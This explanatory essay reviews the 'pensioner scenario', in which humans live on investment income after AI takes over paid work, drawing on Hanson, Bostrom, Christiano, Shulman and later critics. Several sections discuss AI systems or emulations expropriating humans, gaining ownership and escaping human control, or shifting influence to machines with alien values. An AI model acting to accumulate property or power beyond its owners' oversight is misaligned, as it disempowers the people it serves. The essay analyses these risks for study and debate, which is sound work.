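# Living on capital income after AI replaces human labour: the pensioner scenario and how it could fail

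## Humanity in retirement: the idea and Hanson's case for it, 1994 to 2016

The pensioner scenario is a possible future in which humans earn no wages and live on investment income from an economy that AI runs. It assumes that AI will eventually do all paid work more cheaply than people can, so that wages may fall below what a person needs to live. The hope is that humans would own the capital and that it would bring in an enormous income, so that losing one's job would resemble retiring on a very good pension. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began working on the idea in 1994, two decades before the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave his version. The scenario could fail if the population living on the income grew faster than the income did, if the human share of all wealth dwindled without anyone taking anything (dilution), or if somebody took the property by force, law or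 taxation (expropriation).

Capital here means everything productive other than human labour: machines, buildings, land, chips and, on most accounts, AI systems. Income goes to workers or to the owners of capital, and economists call these fractions the labour share and the capital share. A rentier is someone who lives on income from property. A retired bus driver with a pension fund is a rentier on a small scale, and in the pensioner scenario all humans would be rentiers.

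### Why the price of a machine caps the wage

If a machine does an hour of some job for $1, including its purchase, power and repairs, no employer will pay a person more than $1 for the same hour. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year then earns at most $2,000. If the income a person needs to stay alive, called subsistence, is higher than that, they cannot live on what the job pays.

Machines that can do people's jobs do little to cap wages while they are scarce. If the world had only ten of them, their owners would rent them to the highest bidders and everyone else would go on hiring people. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that with few humans and few machines there may be plenty of work for both, and that the danger comes when factories can make more machines than anyone needs. The textbook principle of comparative advantage is therefore little reassurance. It implies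 that people who are worse at everything can still find something worth doing, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum pay for that work.

Recent theory supports the cap. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce the worker's output, and labour's share of income goes to zero. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, still thinks much of today's work may never be automated, because computing power will have more important uses (Fortune, 2026). The cap would apply to those jobs too, since computers could take over the work if its wage rose far enough.

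A falling labour share does not always mean a falling wage, though people often confuse the two. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates them using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap labour for AI when relative prices change. More AI lowers labour's share of income when the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers wages only when the elasticity is above about 3, on the paper's baseline numbers. Between those values, wages rise even as labour's share falls. The $1 machine is the extreme case, in which an hour of machine time is exactly as good as an hour of human time and the elasticity is infinite. Even then, wages might not fall right away. The research group Epoch AI thinks technical progress might hold them up for a time, but finds it highly plausible that they end below subsistence once progress slows and land and energy become the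 scarce inputs.

### What a pension would take

A person who needs $20,000 a year and wants to live on returns alone must own $20,000 divided by the rate of return, which is $400,000 at 5% and $40,000 at 50%. A higher rate of return does not help someone who owns no capital.

High returns also shorten the wait for people who have saved too little. A person who has a tenth of the required sum and leaves it to compound will reach the full amount in about 47 years at 5% and in under six years at 50%, but needs other means of support until then. These figures also hold only if $20,000 keeps buying the same food and shelter, which is far from certain if richer beings are bidding for the same land.

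### From uploads to a growth model

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) described a world in which people learn to copy a human brain into software, unit by unit, before they learn to write human-level AI from scratch. He called the result an upload. In his example, a lender offers an upload who works as a contract lawyer the money for hardware to run a copy of her, and the copy will repay the loan out of its wages. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on what is left. If nobody stops them, a few such lawyers will keep copying themselves until the wage for contract law falls close to the lowest that any of them will accept.

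Ordinary lawyers lose their livelihood in this story, but total wealth rises. Hanson claimed that an ordinary person with diversified assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, would gain more from those assets than they lost in wages: "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer." He also did not expect population growth to use up the gain soon, because an economy growing fast enough outpaces the rate at which people can have babies, at least until someone builds artificial wombs.

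Most people's main asset is their own ability to work rather than a broad spread of investments, and that is the one asset whose value collapses. Hanson suggested markets in which people could trade fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, but he foresaw that many would not bother and would later ask politicians to fix the mistake. In that case, he preferred taxing uploads and giving the money to the losers over banning uploads. He noted that such a tax, counted per copy, would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. He also warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise because they could provoke revolt. Taxing uploads to support humans who own nothing could therefore make those who own something somewhat less safe, and the essay does not settle how much tax would be too much.

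In September 1998 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a formal version, which he worked through in the paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It takes the standard equation of growth theory and adds computers:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers and K all other capital. The exponents show how much output responds to each input, so with α at 0.25, 1% more labour yields about 0.25% more output. Because the inputs are multiplied, more of one raises the value of the others. Ordinary computers therefore complement labour and push wages up in this model. Hanson then splits labour into a sum, L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them. Because H and U are added rather than multiplied, an intelligent machine is a perfect substitute for a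 person.

While intelligent machines cost more than people, nobody builds them, U stays at zero and wages rise in step with output per head. Once the machines are cheap enough to be profitable, investors build them until an intelligent machine earns only as much as any other computer. From then on the human wage follows the price of computers, which Hanson assumes halves every two years. At that rate, a wage of $40 an hour would fall to $1.25 in ten years.

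Hanson's model predicts much faster growth with intelligent machines. He sets the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers, with the human population growing at 1.5% a year and general technology at 1%. Without intelligent machines, output grows 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. With them, it grows 45% a year and doubles in 18 months. Most of the jump comes from applying labour's exponent of 0.25 to computers, which get cheaper very fast, instead of humans, who multiply slowly. Extra output can also now buy extra workers, who produce more output. With the investor preferences Hanson gives as an example, interest rates rise roughly one for one with growth, so the pensioner with $40,000 gets by in this economy.

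The assumptions cut both ways. New capital starts work instantly and never wears out, which flatters growth. Technology improves at a fixed pace however large the economy gets, and scaling up all inputs together brings diminishing returns, which hold growth down. In a variant where technology improves with experience, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Results that sensitive are better as illustrations than as forecasts. (Hanson also cited a projection of his from historical trends, with a median date of around 2025 for the shift to an economy that doubles every year or two. That date has passed without the shift.)

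Two other variants matter more to people wondering whether to expect a pension or a wage. In one, Hanson ranks all jobs by how large an advantage humans have in them, and computers take the jobs in order. Wages keep rising while many human jobs remain and start to fall late, provided the human advantage in the last jobs is limited, so decades of rising wages are poor evidence that wages will keep rising. If the human advantage is three times larger in the job at the 75th percentile than in the job at the 25th, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years, given fast growth and the same fall in computer prices.

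In the other variant, customers insist on human beings for some services, perhaps for the status of having a real waiter. If labour keeps a weight of just 0.05, wages rise permanently with total output, and the economy still doubles every 27 months. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves a matching result for physical work. If machines can never do one essential physical task, and physical and cognitive work multiply together as in Hanson's equation, labour permanently keeps a constant share of output. Because output grows so fast, that share would make wages very high. People would need pensions only if no such work remained for humans, and the models cannot show whether any will.

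In Hanson's model, people do well if they own a fixed fraction of capital. He assumes that this fraction stays fixed rather than deriving it from the model's equations.

### The Age of Em

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) described in detail the society that the equations modelled. "Em" is his later word for an upload, a working emulation of a particular human brain that anyone with the hardware can copy. The typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed. Ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities and work most of their waking hours for wages near subsistence, which for an em, he told Gizmodo, is roughly the cost of renting and running its hardware. Humans need far more than that to live on. They live away from the em cities, earn no wages and enjoy a comfortable retirement on their investments in the em economy. Their total wealth rises fast even as their share of all wealth falls.

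Hanson's working assumption is that the economy would double every month. An asset that kept pace would multiply about 4,000 times in a year, turning $10 into roughly $40,000. At that rate, owning something rather than nothing matters far more than the amount owned. In a 2017 talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson said that most people own little besides their ability to work, and that without assets, insurance or sharing arrangements "they may starve". He expects the change, when it comes, to take perhaps five years, so people would have to arrange these protections beforehand.

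Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, was more positive about humans' position in this world than Hanson seemed to be. In a 2016 post on the website Econlib, he asked whether it makes sense to pity the majority shareholders of General Motors because they do not personally assemble cars. He argued that humans in the age of em would be fabulously rich and ultimately in charge. In another Econlib post, he agreed almost completely with Hanson that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike while humans went on consuming far more than that. But he did not believe Hanson's growth rate. He saw hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's current rate. If he is right, returns would stay much nearer 5% than 50%, and a pension would again cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

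### Why stronger beings might leave the pensioners alone

Whatever their capital earns, slow, unproductive owners surrounded by far more capable workers look easy to rob. Hanson had been answering that worry since 1994 with an argument about law.

Hanson compares choosing robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have no skills to sell there, so it matters little to them if the locals are cleverer or hold strange opinions. They want low prices, some familiar company and neighbours who do not rob pensioners. Hanson thinks humans should choose their robots the same way, and should care more that the robots are capable and law-abiding than that they share human values.

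In April 2010, Hanson replied to the philosopher David Chalmers in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, which considers reasons for fearing robots whose values differ from ours. One is a long-standing fear of strangers, which he sets aside because trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who have little in common. Another is that richer beings may outbid humans. He grants this for things in fixed supply, such as houses with a sea view, but argues that modest savings and secure property rights would keep one's descendants alive. The remaining reasons for fear are war and theft.

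Hanson argues that robots, like humans, will have disputes over property and contracts and will want a way to settle them. If they use the same law among themselves as they use with humans, robbing humans would damage the law that robots also depend on.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argued that everyone outside some small group could always agree to kill its members and take their things. People today could do it to retirees. One reason they don't is that organising it takes effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Another is that a first success makes the next one easier, so every member of the winning coalition has to wonder who will be next. In the 1994 version, if short people kill all the tall people tonight, blond people may be killed next week. Integration is a further deterrent, because victims who live and trade among everyone else hear of the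 plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it, suggest other victims and, if all that fails, fight. Their business partners also lose by it.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson said the laws that matter most are those enforcing retirement and bequest contracts. He argued that if courts enforce these contracts consistently for long enough, nobody can break them without weakening contract law as a whole.

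Hanson made his case conditional on robots becoming powerful gradually and peacefully, staying well integrated with human society, and respecting the shared law at every step. The argument does not cover a single system that jumps ahead of everyone else, or a world in which courts and police have stopped enforcing human claims. The latter possibility became the centre of the dispute in 2025 and 2026.

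Even where the conditions hold, the example of retirees is weaker evidence than it seems, because sympathy may protect the old as much as law does, and an AI might feel no sympathy for humans. A better test is how societies treat people whom most citizens would not mind robbing, such as criminals or despised minorities. Societies have often treated them badly, though such people usually fare better than they would with no law at all. Still, the two deterrents Hanson describes do not depend on sympathy. A conspirator has to recruit others who may report the plot, and a member of a majority that robs a minority has to fear being robbed next.

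Those costs depend on how many strong parties there are. An agent more powerful than everyone else combined need not fear the law, and three agents that together match the rest of the world could plot far more easily than three million could. Humans can be weak and still be safe, since a crowd of strong beings who police one another can protect a weak one as a side effect. Hanson's own forecast raises a problem here, because he expects most em wages to go to about 1,000 clans, each made up of copies of one person who trust each other more than human families do. A plot among the leaders of a few hundred clans is easier to picture than one among trillions of ems. AI systems that run as many copies of one model raise the same worry.

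A reader objected in a comment under Hanson's post *Retiring Humans* that humans are very easy to tell apart from robots. This weakens both of Hanson's deterrents to robbing humans. Everyone can guess which side everyone else will take, so the plot needs less secret coordination. Robots also need not fear being robbed next, because the robbery has a natural stopping point. A massacre of tall people would make blond people worry about which group was next, but it is less clear why a massacre of biological humans would worry an em.

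Hanson has a partial answer. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, he concedes that ems do not expect to become human in the way that workers today expect to become old. But ems do retire, and retired ems are slow and unproductive in much the way humans are, so they would have reason to object if robbing the unproductive became normal. His other answer is to blur the line between humans and ems by mixing the two populations, applying the same law to both, and letting them form alliances around shared interests. Yet he also writes that violence is more common between groups who live apart, and in the book he puts humans far from the em cities and says that ems feel gratitude towards them but not respect. Pensioners have little to trade except their capital, so it is hard to see what would keep them as mixed in with working society as his argument requires.

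Pensioners could also be ruined without anyone breaking the law. One reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal. Property rights would not prevent this, because nobody owns the air. The reader added that hyperinflation would wipe out inherited wealth.

Caplan objected that ems would live through millennia in a single human year, giving them many chances to expropriate humanity. He calculated that if each em generation had only a 0.5% chance of doing so, the risk per human year would be around 40%. That figure requires about 100 generations. At Hanson's typical em speed, a human year holds 1,000 em years, or 40 generations of 25 years. This lowers the risk to about 18% in one human year and about a third over the two years the em era might last, which is still very high. To keep the risk to 1% in one human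 year, ems would have to keep it below about 1 in 100,000 per em year. The 0.5% is invented, and the risk might shrink as em law grew older, but humans would still need that law to last for a very long time in em years. In his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson did not dispute the calculation. He wrote that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the first year or two.

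## Bostrom, Christiano and Shulman on how much owners would receive and keep, 2014 to 2024

Hanson assumed that humans would keep a fixed fraction of capital and said little about what would happen to them after the first year or two. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom started from much the same economy and asked who would receive the income and how long they would stay rich. He assumed that digital minds arrive fairly quickly and cost little, that governments regulate lightly, and that the law protects property strongly. He chose these assumptions because they are the easiest to analyse with standard economics, and he did not claim that such a world was the most likely or the best.

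### Humans compared with horses

Bostrom compares workers to horses, which carriages and ploughs made more productive before cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, and many of the surplus animals went to meatpackers. Machines have mostly raised human wages so far, but they also made horses more valuable at first.

The number of American horses later recovered to nearly 10 million, because richer people took up riding for pleasure. Bostrom thinks very rich owners might likewise pay extra for human artists, athletes or lovers. He adds that the comparison may be too optimistic about humans, since nobody has yet built a cheap mechanical horse that looks, smells and behaves like a real one. If somebody did, demand for real horses would probably fall again.

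Unlike horses, people own capital. Its owners had long received about 30% of world income, and workers about 70%. If machines do all the work and count as capital, the owners' share rises to nearly 100%. That change alone would raise capital income only a little more than threefold. Most of the gain would have to come from growth in output, which Bostrom expects to soar as machine workers multiply, technology improves and, later, people acquire land in space. If output rose a hundredfold, capital income would rise more than 300-fold.

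Many people own no assets that could grow in value. Bostrom notes that 30% of people in Denmark and Sweden report negative wealth, often because they are young and have student loans or credit card debt. He expects members of pension schemes to do well if the scheme holds investments. Many European state schemes hold few investments and pay pensioners from current workers' contributions, so they could lose their revenue as jobs disappeared.

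For everyone else, Bostrom looks to charity and taxation. Paying 7 billion people $90,000 a year would cost $630 trillion, ten times world output when he wrote. But output grew about nineteenfold in the twentieth century, and two more centuries at that rate would reduce the cost to about 3% of output. He thinks AI might compress that growth into a much shorter time. People, unlike horses, can vote for such a policy. The 3% figure holds only if the population stays at 7 billion.

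### How population growth could use up the income

The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that the poor could never escape poverty for long, because higher incomes would mean more surviving children to feed. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), explained that Malthus had been wrong so far because economies grew faster, and populations more slowly, than he expected. But Bostrom thought Malthus would be right if present conditions stayed the same for long enough, because people who want large families leave more descendants, some of whom will want large families too. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman and kept growing even though many members left.

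If income per head rises a thousandfold and output then stops growing, a population that doubles every 25 years would bring income per head back to where it started in about 250 years, because a thousandfold rise is about ten doublings. If only one person in a thousand belongs to a group that grows this fast, and everyone else merely replaces themselves, the same fall takes about 500 years. Low average birth rates today therefore delay this result but don't rule it out.

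Software can copy itself far faster than people can have children. A population of digital minds that doubled every month would use up the same thousandfold gain in ten months. If output kept doubling every 18 months, as in Hanson's model, human births could not catch up with it, but the digital minds still would in under eleven months.

How much this matters to human pensioners depends on whether the new minds share their income. A fund that paid out $1 trillion a year, divided equally among 10 million recipients, would give each $100,000. If a digital mind costs $1,000 a year to run and qualifies for a payment, the mind and its creator together gain $99,000 a year. People will keep creating minds until there are a billion recipients and the payment has fallen to $1,000. Long before then, once there are more than 50 million recipients, the payment will no longer support a human who needs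 $20,000 a year to live. If the number of recipients doubles every month, that takes about ten weeks.

Carl Shulman, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast a tax on natural resources that paid a basic income to every sufficiently complex mind. He said the population of minds would grow almost at once until the payment barely covered the cost of one more. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) called the resulting claims on transfer payments "effectively insatiable". A welfare state that protects humans from falling wages could therefore fail them if it also paid digital minds.

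In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines that at the end of such a process most humans would be idle rentiers, very poor, living on savings or state subsidies in a world full of technology they could not afford. They might take drugs to stunt their growth and so reduce their food bills. They would not even take odd jobs, because an hour's work might pay 1 cent and add 2 cents to the cost of food by burning more calories.

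### Parents who endow their own children

Bostrom's solution is private property. He imagines clans that start with different amounts of wealth and choose their own policies on saving and reproduction. Some spend everything and end up destitute, while others reproduce without limit until their own members are poor. If a clan's capital grows faster than its population, its wealth per head rises whatever the other clans do. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 17* says this requires offspring to receive their resources "from their parents' purses" and not from a common pool.

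This requires courts to enforce ownership and the prudent clans to stay prudent for many generations. They must also refuse to rescue other clans' children, who did nothing to deserve their poverty. If the prudent clans share their wealth, it becomes a common pool again, and in the limiting case every member of every clan lives at subsistence.

Shulman suggested on the podcast that a law could require anyone who creates a child or a digital mind to give it a minimum endowment. If the endowment had to be large enough to live on, no family could grow faster than its capital allowed. He also noted that such a law might forbid creating a mind that would live far better than anyone does today, merely because it would lower the average. Alternatively, jurisdictions with different policies could coexist, but then they could not keep redistributing wealth across their borders.

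Voting makes either arrangement harder to keep. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* observed that most people want everyone to have a vote, almost everyone to be free to reproduce, and nobody to be able to buy an election. If people can pay to create new voters within minutes, a society will struggle to keep all three. An endowment law would last only as long as voters wanted it, and the people with most to gain from abolishing it could create more voters.

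The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel later found a similar difficulty among ordinary humans in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They argue that without redistribution, nearly everything would end up with the richest and most patient savers. But if governments permanently capped the ratio of the highest income to the median, they say, it could end up with whoever had the highest birth rates. Today a large family leaves each child a smaller inheritance and less money for education, which lowers the child's wages. Automation would remove the wage loss, and redistribution would make up much of the lost inheritance. Trammell and Patel do not say whether this would be a bad outcome.

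Their conclusion depends on how a government redistributes. A payment for every birth, such as the "baby bonus" they suggest, recreates the common pool. A single grant of capital to everyone alive today avoids this because each family divides its grant among its heirs, though some heirs would end up with very little and would probably ask for another grant. With humans alone, the problem would take centuries to develop, leaving plenty of time to change the policy, but a government would need to settle the rules for digital minds before the first copies qualified for payments.

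### Why shares of wealth might freeze

Bostrom's prudent clans can keep their wealth as long as nobody redistributes it, but real fortunes have rarely lasted like that. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), Paul Christiano asked why the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had so little predictable effect on the present, and whether AI would change that.

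Christiano, an AI safety researcher, begins with a model that he admits is wrong about today's world. In this model, whoever controls resources now also controls what those resources produce next. If all owners reinvest everything, the economy grows and each owner's share of it stays the same. If some owners spend part of their income, their shares shrink until the most patient owners hold nearly everything and the distribution stops changing.

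Wealth can shift quickly toward owners who save more. If two people start with equal fortunes and earn a 10% annual return, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half the income, the saver is ten times as rich as the spender after 50 years. At a 50% return, the gap grows that large in about 13 years. Bostrom also expected this shift, and wrote that the economy would come to be dominated by "misers who own half the city and live under a bridge".

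Christiano argues that the model fails today mainly because people are the world's most valuable resource, and nobody can own the next generation, who grow up with values of their own. When owners die, the heirs and managers who take over never want exactly what the owners wanted. Someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's income, because most income goes to wages. Governments also tax large fortunes and sometimes confiscate them.

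Machines would reverse most of this. Christiano thinks owners will probably be able to decide what their machines value eventually. Someone who owned 1% of all resources would also own about 1% of the machine workers, and so would receive a full 1% of world income. A machine manager that shared the founder's aims exactly could run the estate forever. Luck would not break up fortunes either. If accidents simply destroy wealth, everyone's growth slows equally, and if windfalls go to somebody else, a large owner can own a proportionate number of the machines that look for them.

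His answer on taxation is less convincing. He thinks machines may win political representation, and argues that if 1% of them share an owner's values, there is no particular reason for politics to reduce that owner's influence. This might reassure someone who owns a billion machines, but a pensioner with a modest portfolio would have few machine voters on their side, and the rest could still vote to tax pensioners.

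The freeze has both benefits and drawbacks for pensioners. People who start with nothing would have no wages to save from, so they could not catch up. People whose returns only just cover their living costs would spend them all, so their income would stay the same while their share of a growing economy fell towards zero. They could still afford food as long as its price did not rise with everyone else's wealth.

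Christiano called the freeze plausible but far from certain. He seems to have worried most about the period just before it, when influence might pass to machines with "alien values", meaning aims that no human chose or would endorse. This could happen without a war or disaster, and the loss could be permanent. He also warned against accepting the loss out of tolerance for other kinds of mind, since the machines might not share that tolerance.

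Bostrom raises a similar worry about investment returns. An investor who is both rich and skilled can earn more than one who is merely rich, and machines would be more skilled than humans. Humans could match their returns only if they could completely trust a machine to invest their savings. That would require solving what he calls the control problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably do what their owners want. Otherwise, the share of the economy that machines own would approach 100%.

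Human wealth might still grow enormously. If machine-owned capital earned 50% a year and human-owned capital 45%, and both sides reinvested everything, human wealth would multiply about 1,700 times in 20 years but fall by about half relative to machine wealth. The fixed shares of wealth that Christiano describes therefore depend as much on control of the machines as on property law.

### Shulman's energy budget

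Shulman estimated how large the income could become, starting from the physical limits of the Earth, in the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). Neither Bostrom nor Christiano made such an estimate.

About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, which is roughly 10,000 times as much power as humanity now uses. Capturing 5% to 10% of it would provide at least a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts. If computers could do a brain's work on the same power, a million watts would run 50,000 of them for every human alive. (Shulman also mentions 10,000 human-sized robots per person at 100 watts each, but a million watts would cover either the brains or the robots, not both.)

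He then prices the work. Millions of Americans earn over $100 an hour, and a machine can work all 8,760 hours of the year:

50,000 × 8,760 hours × $100 = $43.8 billion

Shulman rounds this up to more than $50 billion of skilled labour per person per year at today's prices, and higher still if the machines match the most highly paid people. He says the solar system beyond the Earth offers about two billion times as much energy.

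The calculation assumes that engineers can match the brain's efficiency. This is physically possible, since brains already do it, but engineers may not manage it soon or cheaply. If each brain's worth of computing took 700 watts, the total would fall to about $1.25 billion, which would still be extraordinary. Shulman's conclusion that the economy could become vastly larger does not depend on the exact efficiency.

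The phrase "at today's prices" matters more, because skilled labour costs $100 an hour when it is scarce, and it would not be scarce if everyone had 50,000 tireless experts. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, points out that 20 watts of electricity costs less than a cent an hour. If competition cut the price of expert work to one cent an hour, the same work would sell for about $4.4 million a year. The $50 billion is best read as a measure of how much work could be done for each person, not as a pension to expect.

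The $43.8 billion is also an average over the present human population, and ten doublings of that population would cut it to about $43 million. If the 50,000 machine minds counted as citizens and everyone received an equal share of the energy, each human would get about 20 watts, less than the 100 watts a human body needs.

### Who would receive the income

Shulman told Wiblin and Harris that he was not worried about people being unable to support themselves. Governments already redistribute a large part of what their countries produce, and in some places public spending is half of GDP. If output rose a thousandfold and governments kept redistributing the same share, people would be hundreds of times richer on average. Wiblin suggested that even 1% of world output, spread fairly evenly, might let everyone live in luxury.

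Shulman's answer relies less than Hanson's on people owning shares. He expects that many old capital goods could lose value relative to natural resources, and rights to those resources are unevenly spread. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Australia and Canada have two or three. But much of the Earth's surface is international water, and if waste heat limited growth, governments could allocate permits to emit heat by population. They could divide the resources of space similarly.

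He thinks democracies would redistribute more than they do today. High taxes on wages and investment now discourage work and saving, which leaves less to share. Once natural resources are the main limit on the economy, a government can auction the rights to them with little harm to production, since the auction does not reduce the amount of land or sunlight. A voter who could either earn $500,000 from a job or receive $100 million a year from resource revenues would obviously prefer the revenues. The argument is persuasive as long as voters still decide government policy.

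Shulman is much less confident about dictatorships. Norway and Alaska have shared their oil money fairly widely, but in other places small elites have stolen most of the oil money. Even a brutal ruler today needs people to serve in the army, staff the police and pay taxes, which gives the ruler some reason not to ruin them. If machines replaced those people, the ruler would lose much less by taking their property, or by torturing or killing them. Wiblin suggested that rulers might still want the rule of law to protect themselves, which resembles Hanson's argument that robots would need the same law as humans. Shulman agreed but said much would depend on whom the robot police obeyed. They might answer only to the president, or also to a parliament or the wider electorate, and whichever arrangement came first could be very hard to change.

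He hopes that emigration would protect some people, since a dictator would lose little by letting citizens leave and other countries would be very rich. But those countries would have to let the emigrants in, and a country that pays every resident a fortune has a reason to keep newcomers out.

Shulman argues that the Netherlands and other countries that contribute to AI development should bargain now for assurances, perhaps in treaties, that the leading power will not use its AI to claim the oceans and space. American companies build the leading AI models, but Dutch machines are essential for making the most advanced chips, and Dutch cooperation helps American export controls work. A treaty might not bind a country that had become far stronger than all the others. But the contributors can at least withhold their help today, and they may have nothing comparable to offer once AI and robots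 can make the chips.

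## How the human share could shrink without theft, 2024 to 2026

Bostrom, Christiano and Shulman all considered how rulers, voters or machines might take what humans own. But humans could lose most of their share of the world's wealth even if the courts enforced every contract. AI systems might come to own property that grows faster than human property. Or humans might still own everything, but a few of them might own nearly all of it. Both would be dilution, but they need different remedies, because a ban on AI ownership would do nothing for a person who owns no capital.

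### How AI systems could become owners

Critics of the pensioner scenario have argued since 2024 that humans could start with all the capital, live in peace under the rule of law, and still lose most of their share. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expects the human share of capital to go "to roughly 0".

Part of the argument is that the kinds of capital that are valuable change over time. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland, but factories, canals and railways then grew far faster. People who own houses and shares in today's companies may likewise own little of what becomes valuable next, which could be chips, AI systems or something nobody has invented yet.

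Index funds, the obvious defence, hold shares in hundreds of companies, but only companies listed on a stock exchange. In a period of upheaval, much of the growth comes from new, unlisted companies. Some of these need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares.

Owners also lose out when they know less than the people they deal with. A landlord in 1700 knew roughly what a field would yield and could charge a rent that took nearly all the surplus, but knew much less about what a cotton mill on the same field would earn. Suppose a human leases a site to an AI-run firm that can earn either $1 million or $3 million a year there, and only the firm knows which. If the landlord asks for $1 million to be sure of finding a tenant, a firm that can earn $3 million keeps $2 million. An AI system that could own this money could invest it and would need less human capital next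 time.

Managers have a similar advantage over shareholders. They know how the firm works, while someone with small stakes in 500 firms has little reason to study any one of them. If AI systems ran the firms, humans might keep their shares and dividends but have very little say. They would mainly lose control, though managers whom nobody can check may also find ways to pay themselves.

### How fast small losses add up

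If 1% of everything humans own passes to AI systems in each round of investment and never returns, the human share halves in about 69 rounds. If 50% passes each round, the human share falls below 1% after seven. The critics think established owners today probably capture less than half of new value, which would point to the faster decline.

How fast the human share shrinks depends heavily on what the leak applies to. Suppose that only newly created wealth leaks, and that a round is the time the economy takes to double. A 1% leak would then take about 138 doublings to halve the human share, and a 50% leak would take 16 to reduce it to about 1%. In Hanson's economy, which doubles every 18 months, that is about 207 years for the 1% leak and 24 years for the 50% leak.

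The assumption that no wealth returns to humans is also doubtful. If 1% of human wealth passed to AI systems in each round but taxes returned 9% of AI-owned wealth to humans, the human share would settle at 90%. The wealth that established owners lose today goes to other people, such as founders and employees. The rate of that loss therefore measures how quickly wealth moves among humans, and is little evidence of how much AI systems would gain.

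Humans could lose share even without theft, because they have to spend some of their wealth on living. If they spend 3% of it each year while other owners reinvest everything at the same return, the ratio of human wealth to other wealth halves about every 23 years. AI systems that started with 1% of all wealth would own half of it after about 150 years. The rate of return doesn't affect this ratio, though living standards depend heavily on it. At a 5% return, humans would be about six times as rich after a century, even though the ratio had fallen to a twentieth of its starting value.

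At high returns, people could avoid most of this loss if their spending grew more slowly than their wealth. A household with $2 million that spends 3% a year and earns 50% would have about $85 million after ten years. The $60,000 it spent in the first year would then be less than 0.1% of its wealth.

The critics themselves expect that humans might live much better than today while their share declines over decades or even centuries. But richer owners might outbid them for things in fixed supply, a danger Hanson granted. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that land used to grow food could hold computers instead. Suppose that feeding everyone takes a tenth of the world's land, and that land makes up a fifth of all wealth. Buying enough farmland would then cost 2% of all wealth. If humans' share had fallen below that, they could not afford it, however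 many dollars they had. People who already owned farmland would still have food if they refused to sell.

### Whether AI systems would own anything

Christiano expected shares of wealth to stay fixed because machines would belong to people and work for them. The critics assume that AI systems would own property, trade and invest for themselves. The law does not currently let an AI system own property, so either it would have to change or AI systems would have to control companies that humans owned only in name.

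Much also depends on whether people can solve Bostrom's control problem without making their AI systems less capable than independent ones. If they can, the landlord's AI would know as much about the mill as the tenant's AI, and most of the ways the human share could shrink without theft would disappear. One reply to the critics imagines an industrial revolution in which aristocrats had the same share of the industrialists and workers as they had of the capital, and their industrialists and workers were devoted to making them richer. It is hard to see how such an aristocracy would have lost its position.

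The critics propose preventing AI systems from copying themselves, trading or supporting themselves without human oversight, while allowing AI that acts as a tool. They see little profit in building fully independent systems. This seems too hopeful, because a business would pay more for an agent that can pursue a goal for a year than for one that needs new instructions every hour. But such an agent would not need to own anything. A hired manager can run a company for decades without owning any of it, and an AI system could do the same as long as somebody enforced a rule against AI ownership.

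### What happened to the landed aristocracy

The critics' main historical evidence is the decline of the European aristocracy. It owned most of the capital and dominated politics just as industry began to need enormous investment, yet within one or two centuries it had become a minor force in most industrial countries, in some of them peacefully.

Sceptics of the comparison reply that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average, but that depends on who is counted. England and Scotland together had only 322 peers in 1707, and the families that still hold such titles are the ones that did best. Across Europe, there were perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, about 2% of the population. It would help to know what fraction of the landed families of 1750 have heirs who could live on inherited wealth today, but neither side has produced that figure.

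The decline also had causes other than dilution. In Britain, cheap American grain cut farm rents from the 1870s, and Parliament introduced a new estate tax in 1894, which later governments raised steeply. The tax took property by law, so it belongs with expropriation.

The comparison with aristocrats is more useful for showing why a class of owners might not defend its position. Many aristocrats individually got richer by leasing land to mines and railways or by investing in factories, even as industry weakened their class. Similarly, people who let AI systems manage their savings might each earn more while humans as a group lost influence. The comparison is poor evidence that pensioners would end up in poverty, because many descendants of aristocrats have medicine and comforts that their ancestors lacked.

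### Why wealth could collect in fewer human hands

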